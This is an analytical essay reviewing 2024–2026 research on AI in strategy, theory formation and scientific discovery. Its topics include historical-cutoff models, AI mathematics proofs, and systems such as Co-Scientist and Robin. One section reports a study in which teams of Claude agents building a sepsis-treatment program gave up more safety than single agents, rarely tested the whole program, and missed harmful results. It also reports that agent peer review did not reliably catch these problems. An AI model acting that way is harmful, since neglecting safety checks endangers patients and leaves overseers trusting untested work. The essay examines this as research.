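A general chatbot may be the wrong tool for strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella, Kazemi and Pandey, 2026) presents Aristotle, a system designed around the theory-based view. In the full version, ten specialized assistants help a manager, who stays in control throughout, to formulate a problem, develop a causal theory and evaluate it.

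They tested a smaller version with 976 managers in December 2024. Each manager watched a short video about theory-based decisions, then wrote a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. The managers then revised their plans alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with three of Aristotle's assistants, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts scored both versions of each plan without knowing who had used AI.

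The table compares the changes with those of managers who worked alone. "Experienced" means at least ten years in management, which was true of 184 participants.

| Measure | GPT-4o, all | Aristotle, all | GPT-4o, experienced | Aristotle, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success, in percentage points | +1.7 | +3.3 | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| Manager's confidence in the theory, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.39 |
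| Quality according to experts, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.42 |

On average, Aristotle made managers more optimistic without making their plans better. This could be dangerous under Knightian uncertainty, because a founder who feels surer of a theory may invest more in it before testing it. Managers with doctorates raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points with Aristotle but showed no clear gain in quality. Nearly two thirds of them sent it only one message.

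Experienced managers wrote better plans with Aristotle, and they more often asked it to evaluate or refine their ideas. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes this as improvement "without confidence inflation", but these managers' confidence rose more than the average participant's. Perhaps better plans justified some of the increase. The managers were one of several subgroups, and their gain in quality was only just statistically significant. The estimates are probably too imprecise to show that Aristotle helped these managers more than ordinary GPT-4o did.

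The experiment also left out the parts of Aristotle that help with framing, and the researchers had already chosen food waste as the problem. Nobody went on to build the start-ups. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the work between framing and commitment, as judged by experts, but not about whether framing and commitment should be left to people.

### Agents that leave the problem to one another

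If people are poor at checking AI, agents might check one another instead. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, it would spend an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

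The teams, each with a manager and eight programmers, sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. So a company can't assume that a better model will solve the problem, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

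Agents in the teams tended to keep to their own parts of the program. They tested the whole program less often and were less likely to discover or fix harmful results. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it, worked better, though the benefit varied across models. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

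This is a problem for Evans's proposal if a company displays disagreement but gives nobody the job of resolving it. It also supports Chatterji's emphasis on accountability. Srinivasan and colleagues showed the value of giving someone responsibility and the power to act on it, but because the safety lead was an agent, they did not show that the role requires a human. A director who approves an agent's plan can also assume, like other team members, that somebody else has tested it.

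### When approval adds only delay

The main objection to keeping people in charge is that their approval may be worthless. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) summarizes a Wharton study in which 1,372 people made about 10,000 judgments. When the AI was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Using it also made them more confident, even when half of its answers were deliberately wrong. People who think independently may still make a good model's judgment worse, as happened in the Kickstarter benchmark.

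A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good ideas. Suppose 80% of an agent's proposals would each earn $2 million, the other 20% would each lose $5 million, and each review costs $50,000 in time and delay.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals stopped | Average profit per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | $600,000 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $550,000 |
| Usually follows the agent | 20% | 10% | $590,000 |
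| Rejects one in five at random | 20% | 20% | $430,000 |
| Checks carefully | 60% | 10% | $990,000 |

The reviewer who usually accepts the agent's proposals stops some bad ones, but the company would still do slightly better without any review. Careful review is very valuable, so the objection applies only to poor review.

Sako could reply that people should approve major decisions even if their approval doesn't improve the decisions, because those who bear the consequences have a right to choose. This is a reasonable defence of people's authority, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. Holding someone responsible for a fault they had no realistic chance of noticing may only give the company somebody to blame.

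To find out whether review improves outcomes, a company could randomly divide an agent's proposals into three groups. The first would go ahead automatically, people would review the second, and another model would review the third. The third group is needed because any benefit of human review might come from having a second check, whether or not a person does it. The company would have to count the costs of delay and estimate what the rejected proposals would have earned, perhaps by carrying out a random sample of them.

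With the figures above, a trial would need about 130 proposals in each group to detect the careful reviewer's effect on the number of bad proposals carried out, and about 1,400 in each to detect the effect of the reviewer who usually follows the agent. Companies can run such trials on advertisements or small price changes, but no company builds that many unprecedented factories. A company could instead plant known faults in proposals and count how many its reviewers catch, which would take far fewer cases. But somebody would already have thought of those faults, so a good score might not carry over to dangers that nobody had listed.

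Testing whether people are better at framing would take a different experiment. Researchers could give people and agents the same customer complaints, sales records and budget, and ask each to write down the problem to solve. A single agent would then work on every version without knowing who wrote it. Better results from the human versions would support Sako's view that framing is a human strength. However, someone would first have to decide what counts as a better result, which is itself part of framing.

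## Can a model trained on the past reach a theory its data lack?

Felin and Holweg imagined a language model trained in 1633. Since then, several groups have built historical-cutoff models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. Researchers can ask such a model for a theory that people discovered after that date, then compare its answer with the actual theory.

### The Einstein test

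Demis Hassabis proposed a demanding version of this experiment in a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, transcribed in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). He suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. He would treat success as a sign that the system had all the cognitive abilities people have. He said no system at the time could pass, and one that could was still a few years away.

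*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) used the name before his proposal. It suggested giving a machine only the data available before a famous insight and asking it to reproduce that insight.

General relativity explains gravity as the bending of space and time by mass. Einstein developed it partly from a thought experiment about a sealed lift. A passenger who feels her feet pressed to the floor can't tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space, so he treated gravity and acceleration as locally the same.

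Relativity is a good choice for a test because the older data include a puzzle that the theory solves. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's gravity explains (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb, the astronomer who later argued against human flight, published that figure in 1882. According to general relativity, the extra turn per orbit, in radians, is

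6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, *a* the orbit's average radius and *e* a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury, this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43, and nobody has to adjust a number to make it fit. A judge could therefore check a model's theory against a measurement as well as against Einstein's equations.

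The 1911 date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the idea behind the lift in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by half the angle his finished theory gives. Mathematicians had also already worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model could therefore read Einstein's strangest premise in its training text, but it would still have to connect these ideas and find the equations, which took him four more years. It would also have to read German, and some of the largest historical models have learned almost entirely from English.

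In the position paper *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation, from deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, and induction, which infers a rule from many cases. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but is "structurally incapable" of reaching the premises. Zahavy's argument is that reaching them took abduction, because Einstein had too few observations for induction and nobody can deduce a premise. A model that succeeded with a 1911 cutoff would not fully refute this, because Einstein had already gone part of the way to the premises by then. A 1906 cutoff would be a better test.

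### Building a model that knows nothing later

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a given date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. Researchers therefore train historical models from scratch, although it would be much easier to tell a modern model to ignore everything after 1911.

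University of Zurich researchers trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, on 80 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). daily.dev lists versions with training cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the 3.3-billion-parameter GPT-1900 for the Machina Mirabilis project. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

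Later facts can get into such a collection when, for example, a library records the wrong date for a book or a modern editor adds an introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize documents containing out-of-period phrases and removed those documents. Even so, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters reproduced facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, including the names of laws he signed. The larger version reproduces some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

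A small leak of text from after the cutoff could spoil an Einstein test. If one token in a million leaked this way, talkie would have trained on 260,000 such tokens, or roughly 195,000 words, enough for two popular books on relativity.

Converting scans of old pages to text also creates problems. Modern software makes fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. Training on the older software's output was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

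In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from the training text. Developers often teach a model to answer questions by training it on a modern model's answers, which would bring modern ideas back in. Luo and colleagues instead built the answers from passages written before 1913, and a program rejected any answer containing a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of grammatical words. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, so a modern model still had some influence.

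To check whether a cutoff has worked, researchers measure the model's surprisal at later events. They take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to a description of an event, then divide by the description's length in bytes. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable. Levine and colleagues measured surprisal for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose after its cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for historical models on 2,344 events, but little change over time for a modern model.

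This kind of check can show that a model lacks information about most later events, but not that it lacks information about one particular theory, as an Einstein test requires.

### What GPT-1900 produced

Hla tried to get his model to arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described phenomena that people could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave the model the lift thought experiment. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report on the attempts from *Nature*, where the science writer Philip Ball has discussed the Einstein test.

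GPT-1900 mostly failed. It tended to imitate the way old texts discussed physics without showing any grasp of how the phenomena were related. In one of its best answers, however, light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate quanta.

Einstein's proposal did much more than divide light into pieces. It gave the energy of each piece as *hf*, where *f* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant that Max Planck had introduced in 1900. An electron that absorbs one quantum and escapes has at most

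*hf* − *W*

left, where *W* is the energy needed to get out of the metal. For sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A quantum of violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres carries 3.1, leaving up to 0.8. A quantum of red light at 700 nanometres carries only 1.8, so red light should free no electrons, however bright it is. The phrase "independent pulses" leads to none of these predictions. Nor was the general idea missing from the older text, since Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles.

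A reader who knows modern physics can easily recognise a quantum in such an answer, but a physicist of 1899, reading it among hundreds of others, might have had no reason to single it out. A fairer way to score the answers would be to ask judges which ones lead to a new, testable prediction, without telling them which theory the experimenter hopes to find.

### Hints and small models

Hla's prompts also supplied part of the solution. Suppose that a physicist has to choose the right one of 20 puzzles to work on and the right one of 50 thought experiments, and that someone who gets both right has a 10% chance of finding the theory. Without hints, her chance is

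1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10,

or one in 10,000. If an experimenter tells her which puzzle and which thought experiment to use, it rises to one in ten. The hints have made her look a thousand times better, although her ability has not changed. Hints that led nowhere would make the experiment more informative. For example, the experimenter could mix the lift with several popular questions about the ether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light, and see which line of thought the model pursued.

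Failure is hard to interpret for a different reason. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most with four options.

| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
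| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of them involve things a Victorian could not know, but a model that struggles with school science was never likely to discover relativity. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what models that can do graduate-level physics could discover.

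Historical models are small partly because there isn't much old text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so talkie needed 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 15 times as many. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level historical model, which they hoped to release that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie as one of the largest historical models.

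Training on text alone, even a trillion tokens of it, would probably not produce a model that matches current systems. Developers could add reinforcement learning on old mathematics problems, since a program can check the answers without teaching the model any later physics. This might produce a much stronger reasoner that still has no knowledge from after the cutoff, and its failure to reach the later theory would be more informative than a weaker model's.

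The form of the question also affects how well a model does. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Historical models did best when scored on the probabilities they gave to possible answers, but commercial models wrote much better answers of their own. A historical model may therefore assign a high probability to a good answer that it cannot write. Researchers could check whether this happens with theories by comparing the probability a model gives to the correct theory with the probabilities it gives to equally well-written wrong ones. That would test whether the model can pick out a correct theory that somebody else has proposed, which is a different ability from inventing it.

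### Felin and the builders

In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, Felin calls time-locked models an empirical test of the Galileo thought experiment and uses Ranke-4B as his example. He argues that neither these models nor any other AI can reason about new problems or the future. In his view, the models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time, and when they talk about the future, they only repeat how people talked about it.

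He is right that these models make the test possible, but in his essay he doesn't report any questions put to Ranke-4B, or any answers or scores. He therefore bases his "no" on his account of how language models work, which the test was supposed to examine.

Ranke-4B's builders meant it as a research tool for the humanities and social sciences, for exploring past ways of thinking without hindsight. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents it as a way to give the past a voice. A model that repeats the common beliefs of 1913 serves that purpose well. Ranke-4B's repetition of those beliefs is weak evidence that a model trained and prompted to challenge them would fail.

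Levine and colleagues treat invention as an open question. They suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at ideas that came soon after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter (patented in 1935), Alan Turing's theory of computation (1936) and photocopying (patented in 1942). They have run a simpler test of whether models whose training data included nothing about digital computers could write programs in Python, a language from 1991. They gave each model a few example programs and 100 attempts at each new problem.

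The historical models did far worse than modern ones, but they slowly improved with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the example moved each letter of a message five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the program that moved it back. It copied the example and correctly changed a plus sign to a minus. The change was tiny, but talkie's training text contained no Python programs.

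Allowing a hundred attempts also makes a weak model look stronger. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100. The extra attempts are useful if a program can test each one and keep the one that works. If nobody can tell which attempt is right, whichever one is chosen still has a 99% chance of being wrong.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

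Another experiment tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the question with astronomy. Johannes Kepler's rules predicted where the planets would appear. Decades later, Isaac Newton found a law of gravity that explained those rules and also applied to cannonballs and tides.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network could only predict planets' orbits, as Kepler could, or had also learned the law of force behind them, as Newton had. They simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions were very accurate.

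They then trained it a little further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on each planet. If the network had already organized its knowledge around Newton's law, this new task should have been easy, because the law gives the force as

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The same formula should have worked in every system. Finally, the researchers used software that searches for a short formula to describe a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predicted forces. It did not find Newton's law. As 张 reports, it found a different law for different planetary systems, and each was wrong in its own way.

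A network could predict orbits without understanding forces. Once a planet has completed an orbit around an undisturbed star, the network could predict the next orbit by copying the last one. This works until something changes. If the star's mass suddenly quadrupled, a planet in a circular orbit would be moving at only half the speed it needed to stay on that circle. One could calculate its new path from Newton's law, but the copied path would be wrong almost at once.

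The experiment is good evidence that a system can predict accurately without having found a general law. It's weaker evidence about what a language model agent could discover, because the network was small, specialized and trained only to predict the next position. It could not read earlier theories, do algebra or launch a probe to see what happened. Mullainathan's own proposals address these gaps. He thinks an AI scientist needs to combine existing human knowledge, real-world data and the ability to manipulate mathematical objects. He also thinks researchers should score its theories for simplicity and scope as well as accuracy.

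### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved mathematics problems are another way to test whether models can go beyond their training data. No cutoff date is necessary, because the solutions cannot have leaked into the training text.

In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress. According to 张's summary, he said that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force. He added that it still drew together ideas from the existing literature and did not make a sudden leap like Einstein's.

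More famous problems fell in the autumn. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never off by more than about

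√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π.

There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion. The formula's estimate is about 3,100 too high, well within the limit of 92,000. Computers had checked an enormous number of cases like this, but no amount of checking could establish the limit for every *x*, so someone had to find an argument that nobody had written down.

On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson (November 2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look almost the same, but for a table with 50 rows and columns, a textbook method finds the determinant with about 42,000 multiplications, while a standard method for the permanent takes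 tens of quadrillions of steps. The proofs show that no method using additions and multiplications can compute permanents in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Most mathematicians already believed both of these statements, so the AI only had to find out why they were true. OpenAI's result of October 6, however, went against what experts believed. As Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in very slightly fewer steps than the previous best method. The school method takes about *n*² steps, or a trillion for numbers with a million digits. Later methods reduced this to about *n* log *n*, or some 20 million, ignoring constant factors.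 The mathematician David Harvey, who had helped to reach that bound, wrote in a note on the new algorithm that month that *n* log *n* was widely believed to be the best possible.

The saving has little practical value, but it matters for Felin and Holweg's argument. The model would have learned from text about multiplication that *n* log *n* was probably the limit. If a model could only repeat the most common view, it should have repeated this one, but it produced a method that contradicts it. People have done this too. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, found a way to beat *n*² soon after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had conjectured that nobody could.

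People contributed a great deal to these results. Riemann stated his hypothesis, and Leslie Valiant posed the VP and VNP problem in the late 1970s. The models learned from centuries of human mathematics. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Volunteers had spent years building the library for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the proof the day after its release, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

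None of these people had the proof, though. Their contributions explain how the models got so far, but the models couldn't have copied the result from their training data, which didn't contain it.

### Trained on the past, limited to the past?

These results refute the general claim that a model trained on past text cannot go beyond it. People who make this claim confuse what a model learned from with what it can do with what it learned. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any training text could contain, but a model that has learned to multiply can still find the product of a pair that nobody has ever multiplied.

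Hullman makes a more careful version of the claim in her essay for Chatterji and colleagues. She notes that reinforcement learning is not designed to take a model very far from the patterns of its original training, because the model's behaviour then tends to become unstable. She therefore doubts that language models will ever be capable of radical novelty. The 2026 results suggest that a model can get surprisingly far without leaving those patterns entirely. Each step of a proof may look like ordinary mathematics even though nobody has put the steps together before.

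A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would have done more than repeat the past, even though the axioms already imply every theorem and a proof in some sense only unpacks what people knew. A defender of Felin's view could reply that this makes mathematics a special case, but that reply doesn't support the general claim.

The reply is right that the proofs don't show whether a model can propose a new premise. No axiom implies that light comes in quanta or that hospitals will pay for a new product. Someone has to propose such a premise and then check it against evidence. This is Zahavy's jump, and solving problems that other people have stated doesn't directly test it. The new abstractions in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and the multiplication algorithm give some reason to think that models can invent useful ideas while solving such problems. A strong historical model could test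 the jump more directly, but nobody has built one.

### Decisions without a proof checker

A company deciding whether to launch an unprecedented product has no tool like Lean to check an agent's reasoning. This affects both how far the agent can safely reason and how easily people can judge the result.

With a reliable checker, an agent that makes occasional mistakes can complete an argument of almost any length. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that a version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Suppose an agent writing the shorter version gets each line right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting every line right the first time is 0.9999⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 2,000. But the checker points to the faulty lines,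 and the agent can rewrite them until none remain.

If a product plan depends on 20 assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%. No software will identify the two or three that are wrong, and if the launch fails three years later, the company may still not know which they were.

A weak checker also makes it harder to use unusual ideas, because the wrong ideas that pass the check can far outnumber the right ones, as with the wing designs picked more or less at random. Even if an agent is as inventive in business as in mathematics, a company can't infer from the agent's proofs that its boldest business ideas are worth following.

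Many decisions fall between these extremes. An agent can run code to check a plan's arithmetic, and engineers can test a prototype. Existing data can also provide a partial check, as Mercury's orbit did for general relativity. That check was impressive because Einstein could not adjust his theory to produce the unexplained shift in the orbit of 43 arcseconds per century. A business theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any past sales figures, so fitting them is much weaker evidence.

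The company could borrow the idea behind Vafa and colleagues' experiment. Suppose its agent's theory is that people will pay for the product because it saves them a weekly trip. The company can ask the agent, in separate conversations, what hospital staff, gym members and teachers would pay if the trip were five, ten or twenty miles long. If the agent is applying this theory, the price it predicts should generally rise with distance in all three groups. If the price rises for one group, falls for another and stays the same for the third without explanation, the agent has probably produced a separate story for each, and the company has little reason to trust its forecast for a new kind of customer. Consistent answers would give the company a definite prediction to test with real buyers, though they would not show that the theory is true.

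## Can agents form and test hypotheses in open research?

No software can check a theory about cells or customers the way Lean checks a proof, so researchers form and test theories in a loop. They find a gap in what people know, propose a mechanism that might explain it, derive a prediction that could fail, design and run a test, and revise the mechanism based on the result. An agent that could do all of this would be doing what Felin and Holweg believe only people can do, but one that could do only part of it might still be useful if people did the rest.

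The prediction has to be one that would probably fail if the theory were wrong. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that people want its product because it saves them a weekly trip. A survey has a 90% chance of finding some interest if this theory is right, but perhaps an 80% chance even if it is wrong, because people are polite. Finding interest therefore raises the company's belief only to 11%. The theory also predicts that people with longer trips will pay more. If there is a 90% chance of seeing this when the theory is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong, seeing it raises the belief from 10% to 50%.

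People can do much of the work of forming and testing hypotheses for a machine without this being obvious. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a generic prompt can hide the expertise people used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the answer.

### Research ideas before and after people tried them

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested only the proposing of ideas. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The model-based system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers judged its ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

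However, someone reading a proposal has to guess whether it would work. For a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the group had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from the model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in average score, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Change for experts' ideas | Change for the model's ideas |
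|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected the model's to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the experts' ideas scored higher, at 4.78 to 4.13. The experiment shows that the model's apparent advantage disappeared, but not that the experts had better ideas, because the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

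Si and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the fall occurred because the people carrying out the ideas had changed them. The tournament may have contributed, since the idea that scores highest among many is usually overrated, while an expert who submits a single idea has probably already dropped several that wouldn't work.

The model in this experiment dates from 2024. People tested the ideas it proposed, but they never gave it the results or asked it for a revised idea.

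### Drugs for leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and improve the winners. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hypotheses' Elo ratings kept rising as the system ran. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, goes up when a player wins. Here a model picked the winners, so the rising ratings show that later hypotheses were more persuasive to a model, but those hypotheses may not be more likely to be true.

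Human experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models on 11 problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so the laboratory tests are better evidence.

For the first of these, the researchers gave the system a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists reviewed its 30 leading candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Also testing five drugs that the same oncologists had picked without the system would help show how much it added.

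The most potent of the three, binimetinib, was already a treatment for melanoma. It had also shown limited benefit in a trial of leukaemia patients whose earlier treatment had failed. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet had any treatment. That is a new hypothesis about when to use the drug, but the literature already linked the drug to the disease.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein that other researchers had already targeted in leukaemia with different compounds, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as moderately novel. The table shows how much KIRA6 was needed to halve the growth of each type of cell.

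| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-cancerous comparison) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But the comparison cells were more sensitive to the drug than two of the four leukaemia lines were, so a dose that stopped those cancers would harm the healthy cells more. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This explanation came after the results, but it can be tested on other stem-like lines, where the drug should also work.

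### Scarred livers, bacteria and a reactor

Co-Scientist also proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring. Experts selected three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which is already approved for cancer. Researchers had already tried other drugs of its class against liver scarring in animals, so this too was close to published work.

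The third test concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry antibiotic resistance. Biologists wanted to know how the same pieces reach so many species. These pieces build their own shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into a cell. Within two days, Co-Scientist had arrived at its leading hypothesis, that the pieces use the tails of many different phages. The biologists had already found this in experiments they had not yet published.

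Co-Scientist could not have copied this answer, but some of the same biologists had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The remaining step was to propose that they steal many kinds of tail. The biologists also gave the system a question they knew had an interesting answer, which is a large hint, like those in Hla's prompts to GPT-1900.

A newer version of Co-Scientist comes closer to running its own tests. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected it to a semi-automated reactor that grows materials from gases. The system designed a safer way to make MXenes, which are sheets of metal and carbon or nitrogen a few atoms thick. The reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to MXenes. This tested the system's plan in a physical experiment, although a material that resembles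 a MXene may not behave like one.

### Robin's second round

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, did more of the revising. It worked on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Some cells in the retina normally swallow debris from other cells, and Robin proposed looking for a drug that helps them do it. Scientists tested its first candidates on cells in the lab. One that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase worked, and a second round led to ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme.

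*Robin* (2025) describes a system in which some agents searched papers and clinical trial reports, and another, called Finch, analysed the raw data from experiments. Robin proposed hypotheses and used Finch's findings to choose the next ones. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work.

According to Nature Asia, Robin's suggestions included drugs that nobody had proposed for this disease. *Use of Rho kinase Inhibitors in Ophthalmology* notes, however, that Japan had already approved ripasudil eye drops for glaucoma. Robin's contribution was to connect the drug to a different eye disease through a process in the retina. Glaucoma drops lower the pressure of fluid near the front of the eye, and the retina is at the back, so much remains unknown even after success in a lab dish. Both teams say that their systems' proposed treatments still need clinical trials.

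Machines could generate and test their own hypotheses before language models existed. *The more you automate, the less you see* cites the "Robot Scientist" of King and colleagues, which did this for genes in yeast. It chose only among possibilities that people had encoded for it, whereas Robin could draw candidates from the medical literature at large.

Software can sometimes run tests on people, too. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a master agent coordinates others that handle methods, data analysis and figures for studies with human participants. A web page that takes advance orders is a similar experiment, so a company may need fewer people to run its tests than a drug laboratory does. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the evidence for a complete loop in biology as still often anecdotal, because each test takes time and money and gives only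 part of an answer.

### Ten faults with a score

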